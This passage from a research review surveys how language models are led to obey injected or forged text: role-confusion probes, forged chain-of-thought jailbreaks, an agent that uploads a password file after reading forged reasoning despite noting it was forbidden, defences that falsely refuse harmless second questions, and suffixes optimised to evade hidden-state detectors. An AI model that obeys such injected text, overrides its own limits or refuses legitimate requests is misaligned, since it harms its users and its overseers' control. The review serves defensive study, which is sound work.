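$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{s} \exp(w_s \cdot h_t + b_s)}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "userness", the one for the tool role "toolness", and the one for the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, a common name for a model's working notes.

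They first ran the probe on a conversation with GPT-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. Under the correct labels, the model's reasoning averaged 85 per cent CoTness, compared with 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the final answers. With every label removed, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. With the whole conversation labelled as user text, the reasoning scored 85 per cent CoTness and only 2 per cent userness.

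That was one conversation on one model. A larger test used 200 conversations and four open models. It put users' messages under a tool label, as happens when an email contains something a user might say. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Userness under the user label | Userness under the tool label | Toolness under the tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
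| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

The models judged text more by its wording than by its label. If they had gone by the label, the third column would be close to 0 and the fourth close to 100. The table covers the middle layers, but the same was true at other depths. The models' own answers still scored 85 to 98 per cent as assistant text under a tool label. Ye and colleagues call it role confusion when text gets a role's authority by sounding like that role.

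Position had a similar effect on the system role. When the researchers moved GPT-oss-20b's standard system prompt to the hundredth token of a scrambled conversation, the prompt scored about 5 per cent as system text, although it was correctly labelled. Unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100 per cent. This evidence from inside a different model supports Wang and colleagues' finding about position.

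### Forged reasoning

A model normally acts on the conclusions of its own reasoning. If it recognises that reasoning by style, an attacker can write text that it mistakes for its own. Ye and colleagues had a second model write a short passage that imitated the target's reasoning style and concluded that a harmful request was allowed. They then attached the passage to the request. They tried each attack once and needed no access to the target's weights.

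They tested six OpenAI models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Without the forgery, the attack success rate was 0 to 4 per cent for both the bare requests and standard jailbreaks. The jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's documentation, not from the same experiment. With the forgery, the rate was 17 to 52 per cent on the three GPT-5 models and over 80 per cent on o4-mini and the two GPT-oss models. The attack also worked on GLM-4.6 (92 per cent), Kimi-K2-Instruct (84 per cent) and MiniMax-M2 (74 per cent).

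Forged arguments worked almost as well when they were absurd. Arguments that the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt or owned a lucky coin succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones.

Style mattered far more. When the second model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, their average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In tests on GPT-oss-20b, the researchers also changed one feature at a time.

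| Change to the forged reasoning | CoTness (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75 | 58 |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65 | 42 |
| Replace the five most typical phrases | 60 | 42 |
| Turn clipped notes into full sentences | 42 | 26 |
| Rewrite completely | 20 | 10 |

The absolute figures need some caution. The 61 per cent in the first row equals the average over all six models, while GPT-oss-20b scored more than 80 per cent in the main test, and the paper elsewhere reports a CoTness of 29 per cent for the complete rewrite. The order of the rows is more informative. Replacing one two-word phrase removed almost a third of the attack's success.

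Forged reasoning also worked when it reached the model through a tool. An agent with access to a command line had to summarise a Wikipedia page containing a hidden request to upload a file of passwords. On its own, the request led to an attempted upload in 0 to 2 per cent of cases, except on GPT-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 per cent. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model. In one transcript, the agent noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then uploaded them after reading the forged passage.

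All these models date from 2025, and Ye and colleagues expected developers to train later ones to recognise the attack. It is unclear whether such training would stop only this attack or also correct the models' mistake about whose text they are reading.

### Measured confusion and attack success

If role confusion causes injections to succeed, the probe's score should predict which ones will, before the model generates any text. Ye and colleagues tested this on 626 attempts with forged reasoning, half in the original style and half rewritten. Attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90 per cent of the time in the group with the highest.

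They then tested ordinary injections without forged reasoning, using 212 different frames around the same command to upload the file. Some frames explicitly attributed the text to the user, some copied the message headers of other companies' models, and some gave no hint of a role. Across 1,000 attempts on GPT-oss-20b, attack success rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest userness to 70 per cent in the highest. Frames that attributed the text to the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by userness.

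Perhaps those frames were simply more persuasive, and userness rose along with their persuasiveness. To test this, the researchers fitted an equation that accounts for the role each frame claimed. Here $p$ is the probability that the attack succeeds and $U$ is the command's userness on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + \begin{cases} 0.84 & \text{if the frame claims to be the user} \\ -0.64 & \text{if it claims to be a tool} \\ 0 & \text{if it claims to be the assistant} \end{cases}$$

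Userness predicts success even among frames that make the same claim. If two frames both claim to be tool output, the one with $U = 0.1$ has a right-hand side of about −2.2, which gives a 10 per cent probability of success. The one with $U = 0.6$ has a right-hand side of about 0.8, which gives 69 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, but it does not prove that userness causes obedience. The researchers changed the text around the command and observed both the hidden states and the result. A wording that raises userness might also make the command more compelling in some other way. A more direct test would alter the hidden states while keeping the text the same.

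The probes have other limits. Ye and colleagues used them on only four open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and ran both prediction experiments on GPT-oss-20b alone. Each probe is linear, so it would miss information about a text's source that the network stores in a more complicated form. Its scores must also add up to 100 per cent across the roles it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". A high CoTness therefore means that a passage resembles the reasoning role more than the others, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the model takes the passage for its own thoughts.

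Role confusion also seems to explain only part of the failure to rank instructions. On 160 of Geng and colleagues' conflicting prompts, the ratio of system score to userness predicted whether the model would follow the user's demand, with an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone reached 0.59.

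### Wording and special tokens

Ye and colleagues conclude that role boundaries "dissolve in latent space", meaning in the hidden states. But in Zhan and colleagues' experiments with forged markers, removing the special tokens while keeping the text the same cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four model families. Such large drops would be surprising if role labels had little effect.

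Ye and colleagues tested whether wording could override a genuine label, while Zhan and colleagues tested how much a forged label added to the effect of the same wording. A model that combines several clues about the source would produce both results. Text that imitates another source's style could mislead it, and could do so more often if a special token also marked the start of a new message.

Ye and colleagues' own data show that labels affect the model's internal activations. Their probes learned to tell roles apart on web text where only the label differed, which would have been impossible if labels had no effect. Changing the label on users' messages from user to tool also lowered their userness by 3 to 12 points on all four models. A genuine label is still a weak clue, though distinctive wording can outweigh it, so the claim that boundaries dissolve is too strong.

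The choice of models also matters. Qwen3 is the only family that both groups analysed in this way, and their results for it broadly agree. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, attacks on Qwen3-8B relied mostly on the marker's spelling. Special tokens added only about 8 points or less, though they added far more when the model could not reason first. In that main test, special tokens had their largest effects on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, which Ye and colleagues did not probe.

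*When Context Gets Root* (2026) suggests how role labels gain authority even without deliberate hierarchy training. In ordinary conversation logs, the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt, so a model trained on them learns to give text under that label more influence. Each role in these logs also has a typical writing style, which would explain why style has authority too. Blocking special tokens in outside text keeps attackers from forging the labels, but they can still imitate the style.

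### Defences that learn surface cues

Wallace and colleagues trained a model to weigh instructions from several levels. Some other defences have the simpler aim of separating instructions from data and making the model ignore any instruction in the data. StruQ puts the two in separate, marked parts of the prompt and fine-tunes the model to obey only the instruction part. SecAlign uses preference optimisation to teach the model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to the injected one.

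Both methods reject most attacks on standard tests. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they also reject harmless questions, by putting two exam questions in one prompt and recording how often Llama 3 and Mistral models refused each. The table gives the percentage of refusals on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | First question | Second question |
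|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

On Llama 3 with StruQ, accuracy on the second question fell from 62 to 5 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where attacks often come late in the prompt, so the models learned to reject whatever comes late. They also found that adding a single word common in attacks to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50 per cent, and that accuracy fell by up to 40 per cent on subjects missing from the defence's training data.

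A model should not treat a user's genuine request as an attack just because it comes second, though the two-question test is somewhat unfair to methods designed to ignore additional instructions, since the second question is one. An office worker who asks for a summary and then a draft reply would quickly notice the problem. The study measures false alarms, so it does not show how many real attacks would get past these models. It does suggest that an attacker could try putting the malicious instruction early in the email and avoiding the usual attack vocabulary.

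One way to avoid such patterns is to train on conflicts that don't look like attacks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each, producing two competing answers that are used for preference training. These examples needn't contain attack phrases that the model could memorise, though it could still find other shortcuts in them.

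### Marking every token with its source

A role label comes before a message, and its influence has to reach every word that follows. Several defences instead attach a signal to each token. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares three arrangements. The simplest uses trained special tokens to mark where instructions and data begin. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector to the embedding of each token:

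$$e_i' = e_i + s_{\ell(i)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the ordinary embedding of token $i$, $\ell(i)$ is its privilege level and $s$ is the vector for that level. The paper's own method, augmented intermediate representations (AIR), supplies such a signal at every layer, so it doesn't have to be carried through from the first. Another design, ASIDE, rotates the embeddings of data tokens by a fixed angle, so the same word has different vectors in an instruction and in data such as an email.

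These methods have an advantage over the chat template because an attacker can type something that resembles a role marker but can't type a rotation, which the software applies according to where the text came from. They require the software to know the source of each part of the prompt and the developer to retrain the model to use the signal.

Retraining does not guarantee that the model will rely on it. Wang and colleagues tried a similar idea by leaving a gap in the position numbers, so that the user's text was numbered as if it began 256 or 512 places later. The table compares the percentage of attacks that models resisted after this training, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning that also retrained the role markers.

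| Model and attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Retrained markers | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 33 | 35 | 62 |
| Llama 3, hijacking | 33 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2, extraction | 70 | 75 | 92 |
| Gemma 2, hijacking | 37 | 37 | 50 |

Stronger markers barely helped. The position gap helped much more against extraction, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, but at least half of the hijacking attacks still worked. Although an attacker can't forge the gap, both models often followed the wording anyway. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether such a defence changes how the network represents roles or only adds more patterns to recognise. For ASIDE or AIR, it would be a useful result if the probes measured low userness for a user-style command inside an email.

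### The case for better training

The strongest evidence for training comes from Guo and colleagues at OpenAI, who designed their data with these failures in mind. They chose simple tasks, such as never revealing a PIN, so that a wrong answer would result from the conflict and not the difficulty of the task, and used a program to grade each answer. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not score well by refusing everything. During training, an attacking model tried messages against the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on which ones worked, so the attacks became harder as the model improved.

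The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model resisted the attack or followed the higher-ranked instruction.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |

Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded on a given task shared a bonus, usually $510. They could revise their attacks without limit. Their success rate fell from 36.2 per cent of assignments to 11.7 per cent on the trained model, even though they made more attempts per assignment (52, up from 33).

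These large gains extended to attacks outside the training set, including one that inserted a fake system message. But the human attackers worked on the same types of task that the model had trained on, and the internal injection test used a fixed set of attacks. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing. The training also made the model perform worse in ordinary use. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 per cent on everyday questions, and its user preference score fell from 46 to 40 per cent.

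Ye and colleagues would probably attribute the improvement to better recognition of attacks, which they argue can never cover every new wording. Guo and colleagues did not probe the model's hidden states, so their results can't show whether that explanation is right. A simple first step would be to repeat Wang and colleagues' test, which lifts a restriction in the system prompt itself and checks whether the trained model complies. If it still refuses, it is reacting to the sentence and not to who wrote it. Whatever the explanation, the people OpenAI paid to break the model succeeded about a third as often as before.

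## Where inside the network the model settles on obeying

If the assistant sends the client list, some computation inside the network has turned the stranger's sentence into a tool call. Researchers have looked for that computation by measuring attention and altering hidden states at intermediate layers to see whether the reply changes.

### Attention as competition

Each layer contains several attention heads, which run the attention calculation in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Researchers usually study the last token of the prompt, because its final hidden state determines the first word of the reply. A score $s_j$ is calculated between this token and every token $j$, as in the earlier attention formula, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights, $a_j = \exp(s_j) / \sum_m \exp(s_m)$. The weights add to 1, so one passage can gain attention only if others lose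 it. Suppose a prompt has three tokens: "summarise" from the worker's request, and "invoice" and "send" from the stranger's email. The stranger then rewords his order so that "send" scores 3 instead of 1.

| Token | Score before | Weight before (%) | Score after | Weight after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summarise | 2 | 66.5 | 2 | 26.0 |
| invoice | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| send | 1 | 24.5 | 3 | 70.5 |

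The score of the worker's word, "summarise", stays the same, but its weight falls by more than half. Harmless text can have the same effect. If the stranger left "send" at 1 and instead added 20 ordinary words that each scored 0, the weight of "summarise" would fall to 23.8 per cent.

### The distraction effect

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that injections shift attention in this way in real models. In certain heads, the last token's attention moved from the original instruction to the injected one, which the paper called the distraction effect. The attack styles that succeeded most often also drew the most attention away from the original instruction.

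They used the effect to build a detector. It adds up the attention that the last token pays to the instruction $I$, averages the total over a chosen set of heads $H$, and raises an alarm if the result is too low:

$$\text{focus score} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \sum_{i \in I} a_i^{h}$$

To choose the heads, the researchers used 30 random sentences to compare each head's attention to the instruction with and without a simple injection. They kept only the heads whose attention fell by a wide margin, which made up about 0.3 per cent of the heads in Llama 3. On one public test set, these heads separated attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads together. On five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the detector scored at least 0.97 on both test sets.

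Those tests used short, single-turn prompts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, repeated the single-turn test on the same five models and again got an average AUC of 0.97. On 51 samples from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the average AUC was only 0.57, little better than guessing. Tool results in AgentDojo are much longer, and the focus scores of attacked and harmless prompts largely overlapped.

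The direction of the shift was also less consistent. On the smallest model, 41.7 per cent of heads attended more to the user's instruction under attack, which is the opposite of distraction. A classifier using all the heads reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, but only 0.62 to 0.65 after training on other data. Attention therefore seems to contain a usable signal in agent tasks, but not the one the original detector uses. Because there were so few samples, Kawasaki and Lee draw no conclusions about individual heads.

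Measuring attention also can't show what the model does with the information. A head that attends heavily to the stranger's order might help the model obey it or mention it in the summary.

### Replacing hidden states to test causes

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the reply. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) traces the method to Vig and colleagues (2020) and describes three runs:

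1. Run the model on one prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a second prompt that leads to a different answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite the hidden state at one chosen point with the saved one, then let the rest of the network continue.

If the answer changes, the replaced state contained something that influenced it. Repeating the third run at every layer shows where a replacement changes the answer.

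*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to prompt injection in five models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The system prompt made each model a customer service assistant for an invented company and told it to decline unrelated questions. The user's message contained either an attack or a harmless question. At each layer, the researchers averaged the last token's hidden state over runs where the model resisted an attack. They pasted this average into runs where the model had obeyed the attack and counted how often it now resisted.

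The table shows the percentage of obeying runs that flipped in Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each layer adds two outputs to the hidden state it receives, one from attention and one from a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The last two columns show the results when the researchers replaced only one of these outputs.

| Layer | Whole hidden state | Attention output only | Feed-forward output only |
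|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 24 | 90.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 28 | 89.3 | 7.1 | 21.4 |
| 32 | 85.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 36 | 88.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 |

A simple probe could distinguish attacks from harmless questions with at least 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, including the first. But patching had little effect in any of the five models before 44 per cent of the way up the network. Its effect peaked between 63 and 91 per cent of the way up, where it reversed 77 to 92 per cent of cases.

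The decision in Qwen3-4B probably forms before layer 24, despite the paper's title. Neither of the layer's components accounts for more than a quarter of the effect, so most of the signal must already be in the hidden state that arrives from the layers below. Wen and colleagues therefore describe the layer as a relay, a point where a replacement works well, rather than the origin of the decision.

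### Eight directions and the controls

The hidden states of Qwen3-4B contain 2,560 numbers, and most of them turned out not to matter for this effect. Let $h$ be the last token's state in an obeying run and $\mu$ the average from resisting runs. Instead of replacing $h$ with $\mu$, the researchers moved it towards $\mu$ only along the $k$ directions in which their saved states varied most:

$$h' = h + P_k(\mu - h)$$

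Here $P_k$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. The table gives the percentage of cases that flipped at each model's peak layer.

| Directions used ($k$) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 54.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 74.1 | 70.9 |
| 8 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 72.5 |
| 64 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 80.8 |
| All | 90.5 | 87.7 | 81.3 |

Eight directions recover about 90 per cent of the full effect on all three models. In a slightly different version of the test on Qwen3-4B, eight learned directions flipped 85.7 per cent of cases, while eight random directions of matched strength flipped 38.1 per cent. The choice of directions therefore matters, but a disturbance of this size has a sizeable effect even when the directions are random.

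The most convincing control used prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted across repeated runs, so the wording could not explain the difference. Without patching, the model resisted 57 per cent of the time. Patching the average activation from runs where it resisted into layer 24 raised this to 93 per cent. The average from runs where it obeyed left the rate almost unchanged at 54 per cent, and a random vector lowered it to 15 per cent.

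A test on disguised attacks, such as orders hidden in a role-play, gave a less clear result. The average from undisguised attacks that the model resisted flipped 96.5 per cent of cases at layer 30, and random noise flipped none. But the average from harmless questions also flipped 42.1 per cent, perhaps because it erased much of the attack.

### Varied wording, planted text and agents

The 77 to 92 per cent range comes from attacks that the researchers wrote for one invented company. They also tried 300 attacks with more varied wording from two public collections, using half to calculate the resisting average and half to test it. The peak was still at layer 24, but only 12.2 per cent of cases flipped, or about 11 out of 90, compared with one case for a random vector. The average from the original experiment did slightly better, at 18.9 per cent, so a mismatch between the average and the new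 attacks does not explain the drop. In two collections with more repetitive wording, 70 and 66 per cent of cases flipped, compared with 13 and 32 per cent for random vectors.

To test indirect injection, Wen and colleagues hid attacks in simulated search results on 300 topics. Qwen3-4B obeyed 150 of the 600 attacks. The researchers then patched in the average activation from runs in the same set where the model had resisted. Patching worked best at the last layer, where it flipped 43.3 per cent of obeying runs to resisting, but a random vector flipped exactly as many. They suspected that, because the runs covered so many topics, the average mostly reflected the topics and contained little about resistance.

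To check this, the researchers took the model's average internal activations from direct attacks it had resisted and pasted them into 44 runs where it had obeyed an indirect injection, drawn from a smaller set. At layer 24, this switched the model from obeying to resisting in 95.5 per cent of the runs, and it wrote coherent refusals. Using the average from resisted injections in the smaller set switched 15.9 per cent.

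The follow-up shows that changing hidden states in the late layers can stop the model from obeying an indirect injection. It is weaker evidence that those layers normally determine whether the model obeys. The average pasted into them came from runs in which the model declined a request, and hidden states have a general direction for refusal, so the patch might make the model decline whatever it had been about to do. Pasting the same average into harmless requests would test this. If the patch does cause general refusal, it would keep the office worker's file from being sent, but she would not get the summary of her mail that she asked for.

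Patching one token had even less effect in agents. On Mistral-7B, Wen and colleagues tested 36 successful attacks from InjecAgent and 10 from AgentDojo, and patching in the resisting average worked no better than a random vector at any layer. This held for both the last token of the prompt and the token at which the model began the attacker's action. With written reasoning turned on, the peak rate on Qwen3-4B fell to 21 per cent. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the peak was 6 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random vectors. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons or acts in several steps spreads the decision over many tokens. If so, the late-layer result applies better to short replies from simple chat models than to an email assistant.

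### Blocking attention to the planted text

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed attention directly to study an agent's internals. Of the 90 AgentDojo attacks they studied on Qwen3.5-27B, a 64-layer model, 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. In layers 31 to 47, the last token attended much more to the planted text in successful attacks than in failed ones, mainly in a few heads.

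They then set the last token's scores for the planted text to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero, and let the model write its reply. Doing this in layers 31 to 47 stopped the malicious tool call in 9 of the 28 successful attacks. Making the same change in layers 3 to 27 stopped it in 4, and in layers 51 to 63 in 3.

The pattern is consistent with the middle and later layers mattering most, but the numbers are small. If 9 and 4 came from independent samples of 28, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The model also still obeyed in 19 of the 28 cases, possibly because the researchers blocked only the layers with full attention, and each range contains just a few of those (five in layers 31 to 47). The planted text's content could still reach the last token through other layers, or through tokens that had already absorbed it.

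A second experiment is stronger evidence that attention plays a causal role. Instead of blocking the planted text, Chen and colleagues added a constant $b$ to its scores in the same five layers. In the three-token example, adding 2 to the score for "send" nearly tripled its weight. With $b = -10$, 10 of the 28 attacks that had succeeded now failed. With $b = +10$, 15 of the 32 attacks that had failed now succeeded, and smaller increases produced fewer successes. The results would be more informative if they had made the same change in the other ranges of layers.

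They also tried activation patching, swapping the last token's hidden states between the first and final versions of each planted text, which their attack program had revised several times. This changed the outcome in only 1 or 2 of 28 pairs. They concluded that attention drives obedience rather than hidden states, partly because the average hidden states of successful and failed attacks were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

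That conclusion is too strong. States from similar tasks share most of their content, so their averages would be nearly parallel even if a small difference determined the outcome. On Qwen3-4B, eight directions out of 2,560 accounted for most of the patching effect, and a similarity score over the whole vector could easily miss a difference that small. The weak patching result does agree with Wen and colleagues, who also found that replacing a single token's state had little effect in agents.

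The two studies' findings can be consistent if attention brings the planted instruction to the last token over many layers and later layers pass the result on. Nobody has shown this in one model, and the layer ranges overlap only partly. Layers 31 to 47 of Qwen3.5-27B are about 48 to 73 per cent of the way through the network, while the patching peaks were between 63 and 91 per cent.

### Recognising an attack and obeying it

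A network can represent an attack from its first layer and still obey it. Part of the explanation is that the first-layer probe mostly picks up vocabulary. It separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly in a larger test, but its AUC fell to 0.888 when the harmless questions used words typical of attacks. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, as in "1nj3ct", a first-layer detector caught only 13.3 per cent of attacks. Wen and colleagues' phrase "the model knows early" therefore overstates what the first layer represents, since the probe mostly detects words such as "ignore".

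Later layers contain more than vocabulary, but information in a hidden state affects the reply only if later computation uses it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), which is not about security, tests separately whether a model's hidden states contain a constraint and whether that constraint affects the decision. Training can change how a model uses information without changing whether its hidden states contain it. Qwen3-4B separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly at the first layer both with and without instruction tuning, but the untuned version obeyed 65 per cent of attacks and the tuned version obeyed 28 per cent.

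*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues of Qwen3-8B as an agent. The study covered 634 turns in which a tool result contained an injection and a probe on the model's hidden states detected it. In 47.0 per cent of these turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security vendor Operant AI, compared detectors on 2,000 attacks per model. They measured how well each detector separated successful and failed attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the AUCs.

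| Detector | Qwen3.6-35B, successful | Qwen3.6-35B, failed | Gemma 4 26B, successful | Gemma 4 26B, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens, which translates hidden states into words | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield, a probe for injected text | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

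PIShield was better at detecting attacks that failed, and Attention Tracker was better at detecting those that succeeded. This may be because an attack with obvious wording is easy for both a probe and the model to recognise, while attention to the planted text is closer to what makes the model obey. But the successful and failed attacks were different texts, so wording may account for some of the difference. Attention Tracker also had an easier task here than in AgentDojo, since every prompt clearly marked where the request ended and the outside content began.

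### Detectors under pressure

A detector that reads hidden states needs little extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done. An early example, TaskTracker, compares the states before and after the model reads outside text to see whether the model's task has changed. *Get my drift?* (2024) reported that it worked on six models and on unfamiliar attacks. Wen and colleagues trained a detector on layer 24 of Qwen3-4B. It distinguished attacks from harmless questions with attack-like wording with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a separate text classifier. It also caught every attack in five kinds of disguise, including look-alike digits and base64.

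High probe scores can reflect a weakness in the test. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed that seven statistics about position and text length, calculated without the model, gave AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard agent test. They then compared each attack with the same moment in the same task without the injection. Across six open models, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80 per cent of these clean cases at the default threshold. The probes also flagged 98 per cent of harmless notices that copied the attack's formatting.

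Adding similar clean cases and notices to the training data reduced these false alarms to 17 and 11 per cent. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probe still flagged a median of 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. That figure fell to 82 per cent in applications missing from the training data. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. They see such a probe as a first filter that sends suspicious results to a slower check.

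They did not test adaptive attacks, and other results suggest that such attacks are a serious problem. Wen and colleagues gave an attacker full access to Qwen3-4B and the layer 24 detector, then optimised a suffix that lowered the detector's score while the model still obeyed. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, detection fell from 100 to 48 per cent. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that reads hidden states while Llama writes its reply. The probe caught only 65 per cent of attacks that the researchers had chosen for their low probe scores.

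*PIShield* (2025) reports the opposite, a consistently low miss rate against adaptive attacks on four benchmarks. The results may differ because the detectors differ, or because the attack on PIShield was weaker. A single successful suffix proves that a detector can be bypassed, but an optimiser can fail to find a suffix that would work.

The stranger would not have the access needed to run these optimised attacks on a closed model. Even on an open model, the suffix that halved detection at layer 24 lowered the separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5 to 60 per cent. Running both the probe and the classifier would therefore catch some attacks designed to evade the probe alone, though an attacker who knew about both could optimise against them together.

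## Refusal training and the first words of the answer

In a jailbreak, the user types a request, the template labels it correctly, and the model answers even though its developer trained it to refuse. This doesn't require the model to obey the wrong person, as an assistant does when it sends out the client list.

A harmless example can stand in for the dangerous requests that researchers test. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot for readers of its detective novels and trains it never to name the murderer, but one reader wants to know who it is.

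### Two explanations for failed refusals

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. The reader might tell the chatbot to start its reply with a cheerful promise to help and then name the murderer. The instruction about the opening is harmless, so the chatbot's training favours following it. After that promise, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation.

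The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. The chatbot may have learned Morse code from the web, while every refusal in its training data responded to a question in plain English. If the reader asks a harmful question in Morse code, the chatbot may understand it and answer instead of refusing.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which were then among the strongest models. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of requests each model answered.

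| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3 | 0 |
| Told to open with an enthusiastic phrase | 22 | 0 |
| Told to open with a plain greeting | 6 | 0 |
| Told to avoid the usual words of a refusal | 25 | 16 |
| Same rules, reversed | 0 | 0 |
| Request and answer both in base64 | 34 | 38 |
| Only the request in base64 | 9 | 0 |
| These techniques combined, with further format rules | 94 | 81 |
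| At least one of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

Each request counts for about 3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But in the controls, changing the required opening to a plain greeting, or reversing the rules about wording, removed most or all of the effect on GPT-4, so the attacks did not work merely by adding instructions.

The base64 results show how a new ability can create a weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3 per cent of the base64 requests, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would acquire more such abilities, and that refusal training would have to cover them all. They also doubted that scale would resolve competing objectives, because developers train the model to pursue goals that conflict.

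Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak, and even refused a harmless request in the same role-play, but remained vulnerable to other attacks.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models' weights or training data, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and says the causes are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks combining techniques a model resists separately provide support for mismatched generalisation. The misspelling study by Li, Wu and Liu supports it more directly, because they found no deliberately broken-up words in public safety-training data.

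### Why the opening matters so much

A model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a complete answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a request $x$ is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A single factor close to zero makes the whole product small, so training can make a forbidden answer very unlikely by changing only the first few factors. The example below uses invented figures to show the consequence. It divides the chatbot's answer into an opening that agrees to help and a continuation that names the murderer.

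| Chatbot | Chance of the opening | Chance of the name after that opening | Chance of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| After shallow refusal training | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| After deeper refusal training | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

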